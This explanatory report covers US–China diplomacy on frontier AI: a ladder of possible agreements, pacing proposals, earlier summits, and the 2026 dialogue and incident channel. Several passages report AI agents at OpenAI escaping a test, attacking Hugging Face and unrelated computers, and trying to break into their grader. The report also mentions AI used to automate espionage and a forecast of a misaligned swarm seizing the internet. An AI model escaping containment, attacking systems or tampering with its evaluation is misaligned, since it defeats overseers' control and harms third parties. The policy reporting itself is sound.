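# Could US and Chinese leaders agree to pace frontier AI and limit its risks?

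## What would a US–China agreement on AI pacing and risk contain?

In a US–China agreement on artificial intelligence, the two governments would make promises about the most capable AI systems, including what each will tell the other, what it will forbid and how it will test new models. The most ambitious version would also cover how fast each government lets its companies build these systems. Parts of such an agreement exist, but no complete one does. The two presidents began to discuss the subject directly in 2026.

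Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A single model can write software, answer questions in virology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Developers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. If these figures are right, a US–China agreement would cover about 90 per cent of that capacity.

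### The risks that governments discuss

Cyberattacks are the best-documented danger. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused Beijing of using them to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

The risk that AI will help someone make biological weapons is still a forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a model could guide an untrained person through designing, making and releasing a pathogen, which until now has taken years of specialist training. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block such answers. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), these filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, so a company can save a significant amount by not using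 them.

Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and people cannot easily stop it. In July 2026 a group of AI agents (programs that act over many steps without supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the summary of the investigation in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

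Military escalation is a concern because software could speed up a crisis until nobody has time to think. For example, an early-warning system could mistake a satellite reading for a missile launch, and a second system could recommend a response before any officer has checked the warning. The presidents of both countries took that possibility seriously enough to affirm in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

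### A ladder of possible agreements

Proposals for a deal range from regular meetings to a limit on AI development. The proposals below are ordered from easiest to hardest, judged by how much each government would have to change.

| Rung | What the two governments promise | What each has to do the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular dialogue | To meet on a fixed schedule | Name a lead official, give technical experts a mandate, set the dates |
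| 2. Incident channel | To warn each other of a serious AI event | Staff a line at all hours, define an incident, order companies to report to the government |
| 3. Ban on particular uses | To keep AI out of a named activity | Change military orders or criminal law, and make developers block the use |
| 4. Shared testing practice | To test new models for the same dangers in comparable ways | Send its testing body to agree methods with the other side's, and make developers submit their models |
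| 5. Limits on release | To hold back models that fail the tests | Give an agency the power to block or withdraw a model |
| 6. Pacing | To keep development within an agreed speed or set of conditions | Choose a measure, set the limit, make developers report against it, and let the other side check |

A dialogue requires little from either government, but its value depends on who attends. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters before Trump's trip to Beijing that China had used talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, often sending diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. She would judge how serious a dialogue is by whether technical experts attend. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a post that Bill drafted with an AI model for the China newsletter Sinocism, gives a detailed plan. Treasury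 Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue, with quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups in between.

The second rung is a hotline for AI incidents, and the difficulty is mostly in defining its terms. When the White House announced an incident channel with China in September, it did not specify which events would justify a call or what notice each side would owe, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Another difficulty is that private companies run the frontier models, so a government can pass on only what its companies have told it. Anthropic has proposed US rules that would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident to a federal agency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That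 deadline is sensible for a regulator but far too slow for a government trying to work out, during an attack on its power grid, whether anyone ordered it.

How hard a ban would be to carry out depends on what it covers. Each government commands its own nuclear forces, so it can order that a human stay in charge of them. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would have to cover private firms' products. It would be weakest against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models, including their filters. A ban on AI-assisted hacking would be harder still, because each government would have to give up a tool it is acquiring. Both are testing what frontier models can do in offensive cyber operations, and Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which conducts much US espionage, was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos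 model.

An agreement on testing could build on existing practice, but there is no common standard. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model warrants extra caution, The Korea Times notes, but governments and companies don't have to use the same ones. Anthropic's proposal would require outside testers to examine models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The AI blogger thezvi is sceptical, observing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test before release and that outside testing is now standard too. This testing is weak because a bad result need not have any consequence.

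Rung 5 would let a government agency block or pull an AI model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic models its proposal on US aviation safety, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it flies. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The US government has already held models back without such a law. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools, computing services or models abroad), Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The US government therefore already has a rough form of this power. A US–China agreement would add a common standard for using it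 and an obligation to the other country to do so.

The ladder ranks these steps by difficulty, but the two governments need not take them in order. The Korea Times would begin near the top, with a slowdown that buys time to build verification, independent assessment and incident monitoring. Amodei would begin lower down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his sequence for China starts with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons (rung 3), then moves to testing before release (rung 4) and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves (rung 6). He thinks a complete global pause, which would go further, is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

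### What pacing means

Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development. A government could slow the work, cap it, or allow each new step only if safety conditions are met. Two statements from inside the industry made the idea a topic of discussion in 2026.

The first was "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by the end of July. Their one request was that Washington back joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, by which they mean AI systems doing the research that produces the next ones. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and reads it as preparation for future coordination.

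They went to a government because no single company or country can slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, so all of them keep going, even if every one would prefer a slower race. States face the same problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require either government to trust the other.

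In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. First, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. Second, he thought that a swarm as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He now argued that even an extra year or two of safety work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

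He was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do by themselves and would need government support.
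3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed US legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted Washington to talk to China about safety while keeping US export controls.

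The state-backed *Global Times* objected to the second half of that, calling the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Whatever the motive, the objection has some force as a point about drafting. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An identical speed limit for both countries could do that by preserving whatever gap existed when they signed. A pacing agreement would therefore have to address the two countries' relative positions as well as their speed.

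An agreement would also need a unit of measurement, and nobody has a good one. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". Arms-control treaties could cap missiles because satellites could count them. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Compute is easier to measure than self-improvement, but Anthropic expects the amount needed to build a dangerous model to fall, so a fixed cap would become less effective every year.

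Conditions for further development may be easier to write down than a rate. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". Under this approach, the two governments would agree on what a developer must demonstrate before it starts the next, larger training run, and the pace would depend on how long that took. This form of rung 6 depends heavily on rung 4.

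### The text and the people who can agree to it

Governments record their understandings in documents that commit them to very different degrees. The weakest is a readout, which is one government's account of a meeting and is not signed by the other. The White House fact sheet on the September summit is a readout. In a joint statement, both governments approve the same words, but the promise is political, so a government that breaks it faces embarrassment rather than a legal claim. A memorandum of understanding usually sets out a working arrangement, such as who calls whom and how often, and most are not legally binding. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a document with any title can be binding if the states meant it to create obligations in international law.

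In US law, an executive agreement binds the country internationally, but the president can conclude it on his own powers or with authority from Congress, without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present that the Constitution requires for a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. A treaty is harder to obtain than an executive agreement and somewhat harder to abandon, although US presidents have withdrawn from arms-control treaties too.

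A memorandum is enough for less ambitious measures, such as a dialogue or an incident channel. Limits on release and pacing also need force in domestic law, because a promise between governments does not by itself give a US agency the power to stop a company from training or selling a model.

Officials can negotiate only within their mandate. A treasury secretary cannot promise to change nuclear procedures, or offer looser chip controls in return for model testing when another department issues the licences. A US president can overrule departments and trade a concession in one field for a gain in another. Xi Jinping has even broader authority because he leads the Communist Party and the armed forces as well as the state. But neither leader can draft a testing protocol in a single meeting, and a US president cannot commit Congress to pass a law.

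That leaves a great deal of technical drafting, some of which people outside government could do. Diplomats distinguish official talks between governments (Track 1) from unofficial talks among experts who have no government mandate (Track 2). Because nothing said in Track 2 talks commits anyone, participants can try out wording and suggest concessions that would be awkward for an official to raise. For instance, scientists from the two countries could draft the definition of an AI incident that the September announcement left out, and a Track 1 delegation could then adopt or reject it.

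## What did US and Chinese leaders agree on AI before 2026?

Before 2026, US and Chinese leaders had agreed on two things about AI. In November 2023 they said their governments should discuss its risks, and in November 2024 they said humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments held talks once and issued no joint text. The nuclear statement is a single unsigned sentence, but it was the only specific limit on AI the two presidents had jointly endorsed by the end of 2025.

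### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In its one sentence on AI, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that the leaders wanted to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks among exchanges to promote, next to a working group on illegal drugs, without mentioning AI risk or safety. It also includes Xi's complaint that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting China's interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the AI agreement modest and found the Chinese wording vaguer than the American.

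The talks took six months to arrange. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), a US official told reporters beforehand that the two sides would exchange views on technical risks, without any particular deliverables. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* quotes an official who ruled out joint research and said US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Washington had therefore refused to negotiate over Xi's main complaint about technology before the talks began.

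The US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists six bodies represented in it: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

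The meeting yielded no decisions or joint statement, China-US Focus (2024) reported, and each government published its own account afterwards. The White House said the Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not specify the misuse. The Chinese said they had taken a "stern stance" on US restrictions and pressure, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*. They also wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI rules. Both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, and promised to carry out what their presidents had agreed in California.

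Observers disagree about what went wrong in these talks. Ryan Hass, a former US official who now directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the session "shambolic" in the podcast episode *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026). He said the diplomats had not prepared it, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

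The published attendance only partly supports the second account. A regional diplomat led the Chinese team, but four of the six bodies deal with technology, industry or the economy. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe Geneva as a meeting about military AI, which is hard to reconcile with neither government listing a defence ministry among those present. Hass's explanation fits better. Shortly before the session, a US official would not tell reporters whether nuclear weapons would be a priority.

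### One sentence in Lima

Biden met Xi for the last time as president on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House said they also agreed more broadly on the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

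China published two accounts of the meeting. The main readout, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words as the US readout but omits the commitments on AI risk and military AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer account by its spokesperson, includes both. The nuclear sentence is therefore the only one of the three commitments in every version. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* found it the one notable development in a US readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

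Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the agreement as a beginning. "You need to start somewhere", he told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might prove unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Donald Trump, who would take office in two months, had given any assurance that he would carry the agreement forward.

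### Texts signed with other countries

The two governments also considered several wider texts on AI in these years. None of them is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| US-led UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
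| China-led UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Sponsored |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The Bletchley Declaration came out of a British summit two weeks before Woodside. Its signatories agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, and The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) cites China's signature as a sign that it was playing an active part internationally. At the United Nations, the US sponsored a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China sponsored one on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Each government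 could easily support the other's resolution because neither text named a practice that either country would have to stop.

The record of agreement worsened from September 2024. China did not endorse the Seoul text, the new Trump administration did not endorse the Paris one, and by early 2026 neither country would endorse a declaration on military AI that some smaller powers accepted. China's refusal in Seoul is the most puzzling, because that text also called for human control over nuclear weapons, a principle Xi accepted two months later. When a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed, he referred her to Beijing.

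### Why the nuclear sentence succeeded

Relations did not improve much between Geneva and Lima, so the difference in outcome needs another explanation. The subject at Lima was narrower, the promise required little of either government, and experts in unofficial talks had spent years on the wording.

The US official who briefed reporters before the Geneva meeting expected a discussion of "the full range of risks", and both sides used that broad agenda to raise their grievances. The Lima sentence covers only one decision about nuclear weapons, which each government controls itself. The Lima meeting was at least as broad as Geneva, and Xi also objected to US technology restrictions there, but neither side made the nuclear sentence depend on that dispute.

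The Lima sentence's narrowness may also partly explain why China accepted it after refusing to endorse the Seoul text. The Seoul text covered military AI in general, and its nuclear clause covered every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China may have had other reasons for refusing in Seoul, including reluctance to endorse a text drafted under a US ally's leadership, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

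MacCarthy and Schonander argue most forcefully that the Lima promise required little of either government. They say that neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought it a good idea to keep humans in control, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. US policy supports this argument. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, a broader commitment than the one Biden affirmed at Lima. Outsiders know far less about Chinese practice, though China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first gives it less reason to automate a launch.

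The promise would have been just as easy to make at Woodside, so its ease does not explain why it took another year. Before that summit, experts told reporters that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement and that the Chinese seemed receptive, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Sullivan would say only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

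The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, has paid for much of it.

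At a January 2025 event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), several participants described the dialogue's work. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said its founders feared an arms race between two governments that barely spoke to each other about AI. They had noticed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons formed first between the two Cold War superpowers and then reached other countries, and they hoped AI norms would do the same. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said the experts had examined target identification, compliance with international law, training data and the safety of military systems.

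They soon found that they were using the same words for different things, so they began a glossary. They discussed the first six terms, including weapons systems and autonomy, at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They published the glossary that August, three months before the Lima meeting. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on it, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the two teams identify where they saw risks differently. They could differ over a phrase like "human control", which one side might take to mean that a person gives the final approval, while the other might expect that person to understand the reasons for the decision too.

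Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, made the most direct claim that the dialogue had influenced Biden and Xi. He said the participants had agreed, among other things, that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and were proud to see the two leaders endorse this. The claim is plausible. R. David Edelman, another American participant, said on the *From Geneva* podcast that officials don't have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours and rely on outside experts to suggest directions.

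But Kahl did not say that officials took their wording from the dialogue, and the people claiming credit for it are those who ran it. The principle was already US policy. Not every Chinese scholar expected the breakthrough to come from the military side. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, which CSIS translated, Tsinghua researchers writing after Woodside saw some consensus on defence principles but expected more from talks on crime and terrorism. The dialogue had also been running for more than four years when the Geneva session failed.

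The unofficial talks probably made the Lima sentence easier to write and less risky to propose. The two governments could agree to it because neither had to change what it was doing. A pacing agreement would require far more of both, so the Lima sentence is weak evidence that the two presidents could reach one.

### What the sentence left open, and what followed

Neither government defined "human control". The wording would arguably allow an officer to have only two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and no independent way to check it. The statement also leaves out the systems that inform the decision, such as early warning, intelligence analysis and targeting. Both countries could automate everything up to the final order and still comply, so the statement does not reduce the danger of a false missile warning. The presidents provided no means of checking compliance and named no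 officials to continue work on the subject.

Neither government took it further before 2026. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By September, the countries had gone more than two years without an official AI conversation, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She considers the main obstacles political, since experts were already discussing many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings.

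Trump and Xi had a chance to revive the talks when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, but the meeting was about trade. In China's account, Xi named AI as one of several fields suited to cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, technology analyst Paul Triolo describes the result as a pledge by each side to avoid steps the other saw as a major escalation, above all US controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths. The truce put no limit on AI itself, though it may have made later AI talks easier.

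The unofficial dialogue continued through the gap and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its members also tried to work out which military uses of AI the governments should address next. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of a joint publication, proposed a way to rank possible crises and decide which ones the two countries might be able to agree on first. In her contribution to the same publication (2025), Xiao praised the effort but saw significant obstacles to genuine cooperation while the rivalry lasted.

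Around the time of the Beijing visit, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, made the clearest proposal for building on the Lima commitment. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, he would extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, bring it into the United Nations, and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree which uses are acceptable. They had not begun that work by the end of 2025, and they did not speak jointly about military decisions again until 2026.

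## What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Both governments have put two results on AI in writing: a dialogue between officials, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Two more results rest only on spoken remarks by American officials after the November meeting. The officials said that both presidents want humans involved in military decisions, and that the two will set "joint guardrails" for AI. None of the four results would slow the development of frontier AI.

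The table places each outcome on the ladder of possible agreements, which runs from regular dialogue (rung 1) to pacing (rung 6).

| Outcome | American account | Chinese account | Form | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI (Beijing, May) | Bessent's public remarks | Spokesman's answer at a briefing | Separate oral statements | 1 |
| Next exchange by November (Washington, September) | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry readout | Separate readouts | 1 |
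| Channel for AI incidents (Washington, September) | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry readout | Separate readouts | 2, once it works |
| Exchange of testing practice (expected in November) | Bessent's speech | General call for coordination on safety risks | One official's expectation | A step towards 4 |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen, November) | Bessent's television interview | Xi's general call for human control of AI | One official's oral account | 3, if China confirms it |
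| "Joint guardrails" (announced 20 November) | Trump's remarks to reporters | General pledge of more cooperation on AI | President's oral remark | Unknown, since he named no limit |

### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and neither government mentioned AI in its main written account of the visit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft orders, farm purchases, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) lists health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement among the fields for more exchange. Officials afterwards described only an agreement to start talking about AI, and neither document supports some news aggregators' claim that the two presidents signed an AI pact in Beijing.

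Bessent was the first to disclose the agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed Bessent's remarks on 19 May, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo was answering a question at a daily press briefing. He gave no agenda, date or list of participants for the dialogue.

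Bessent and Guo described different purposes for the talks. Bessent said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, AI Safety in China reported, and he ranked the talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. Guo said the two countries should promote the development of AI as well as its governance. The difference could matter because any serious attempt to keep strong models away from criminals and terrorists would have to deal with the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Before the visit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, had hinted at a wider agenda when he called for a "race to the top" on safety.

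Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted the US-China dialogue to include exchanges of safety-incident reports and methods for evaluating models. She warned that China would not accept a place in a risk-assessment system that the United States had defined alone. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the value of the Beijing meeting lay in sustained dialogue rather than in any immediate breakthrough.

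Even the dialogue began later than Bessent expected. In May he said talks could start within four to eight weeks, though China had not confirmed that timetable. By July the talks were planned for September and Bessent was to lead the American side, but the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. The two governments discussed AI on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after Trump left Beijing.

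### New York: AI at the trade talks

This first session took place during a round of trade talks in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, which included Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, its headline subject, which says the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry described the session as the countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but the Biden administration had held one in Geneva in 2024.

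Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that bear on national security. Neither government has published an agenda or a full participant list, so it is unclear whether anyone with technical knowledge of AI attended. Melanie Hart had suggested judging how serious a dialogue is by whether such people take part.

One advantage of choosing trade negotiators was that Bessent and He were already bargaining over tariffs for their presidents and could prepare an outline for the summit later that week. But neither man commands soldiers or runs a body that tests AI models. China had sent people from its science and industry ministries to the Geneva session, though that session still failed.

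### Washington: the dialogue and the incident channel

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. The next morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Hours later Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Bessent had just proposed a formal channel with China, which Roytburg took as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

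The written results followed over the next two days. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange would occur by November, and the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry published a one-page readout on 26 September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments agreed on a mechanism for AI incidents and a further AI dialogue in November.

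The two sides used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. But Xi had said "AI" at the White House, and Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. Though minor, the difference shows why one government's readout is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

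CBS News also reports that, according to China, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries. If signed, it would be firmer than any document they have produced on AI, though it would cover military crises in general.

The incident channel is the most concrete AI result of the year, but most of its terms are missing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed something similar in May, along with joint exercises. She warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction in the other for a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent that mistake, but only if both sides knew when to call.

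The American proposal in New York covered only incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The fact sheet extends the channel to "SI incidents" but does not define them. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the definition matters. Washington could have treated the attack as a matter for the companies and the police, and told Beijing nothing, if the channel covered only national-security threats. A broader definition would have required Washington to tell its main rival about a serious failure at a leading American developer, perhaps before anyone understood the cause.

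Neither government has said which office would receive a warning or whether giving one would be compulsory. There is also no public sign that the channel is operating. On 10 November, seven weeks after the New York talks, Bessent still described it as a channel the two sides had agreed to establish, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

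AI companies had been asking for something similar. The day before the summit talks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that he wanted fast, shared incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global alert system. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on biological weapons work, then adding ways for governments to check each other's commitments, and setting up the alert system last. The US and China started with the alert system, perhaps because it does not require either country to give up any use of AI.

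American officials soon set limits on what the talks could become. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American work to China. His reluctance could also affect less ambitious plans, because even exchanging safety tests can reveal what a country's models can do.

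Analysts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing was more hopeful, telling CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone could. For AI, the success of that effort depends on whether officials have met since the summit.

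### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public confirmation that Trump and Xi have agreed on anything about AI in 2026. English-language news coverage has not reported a separate AI session in November, so it is unknown who would have led the delegations.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the White House's promise of an "exchange". The South Korean news agency Yonhap thought this probably meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, while CBS News described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November. Bessent's 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations fits either reading. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

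It is more likely that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen served as the promised exchange on AI, or that officials let the date pass, than that officials held unannounced talks there. Such talks were possible, since Bessent was in Shenzhen and sat with Trump at the start of the meeting. But the two governments publicised comparable work on trade. Their Board of Trade, which the presidents created in May, first met by video link on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry disclosed the meeting within a week, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The governments would probably have announced an AI session of similar standing too.

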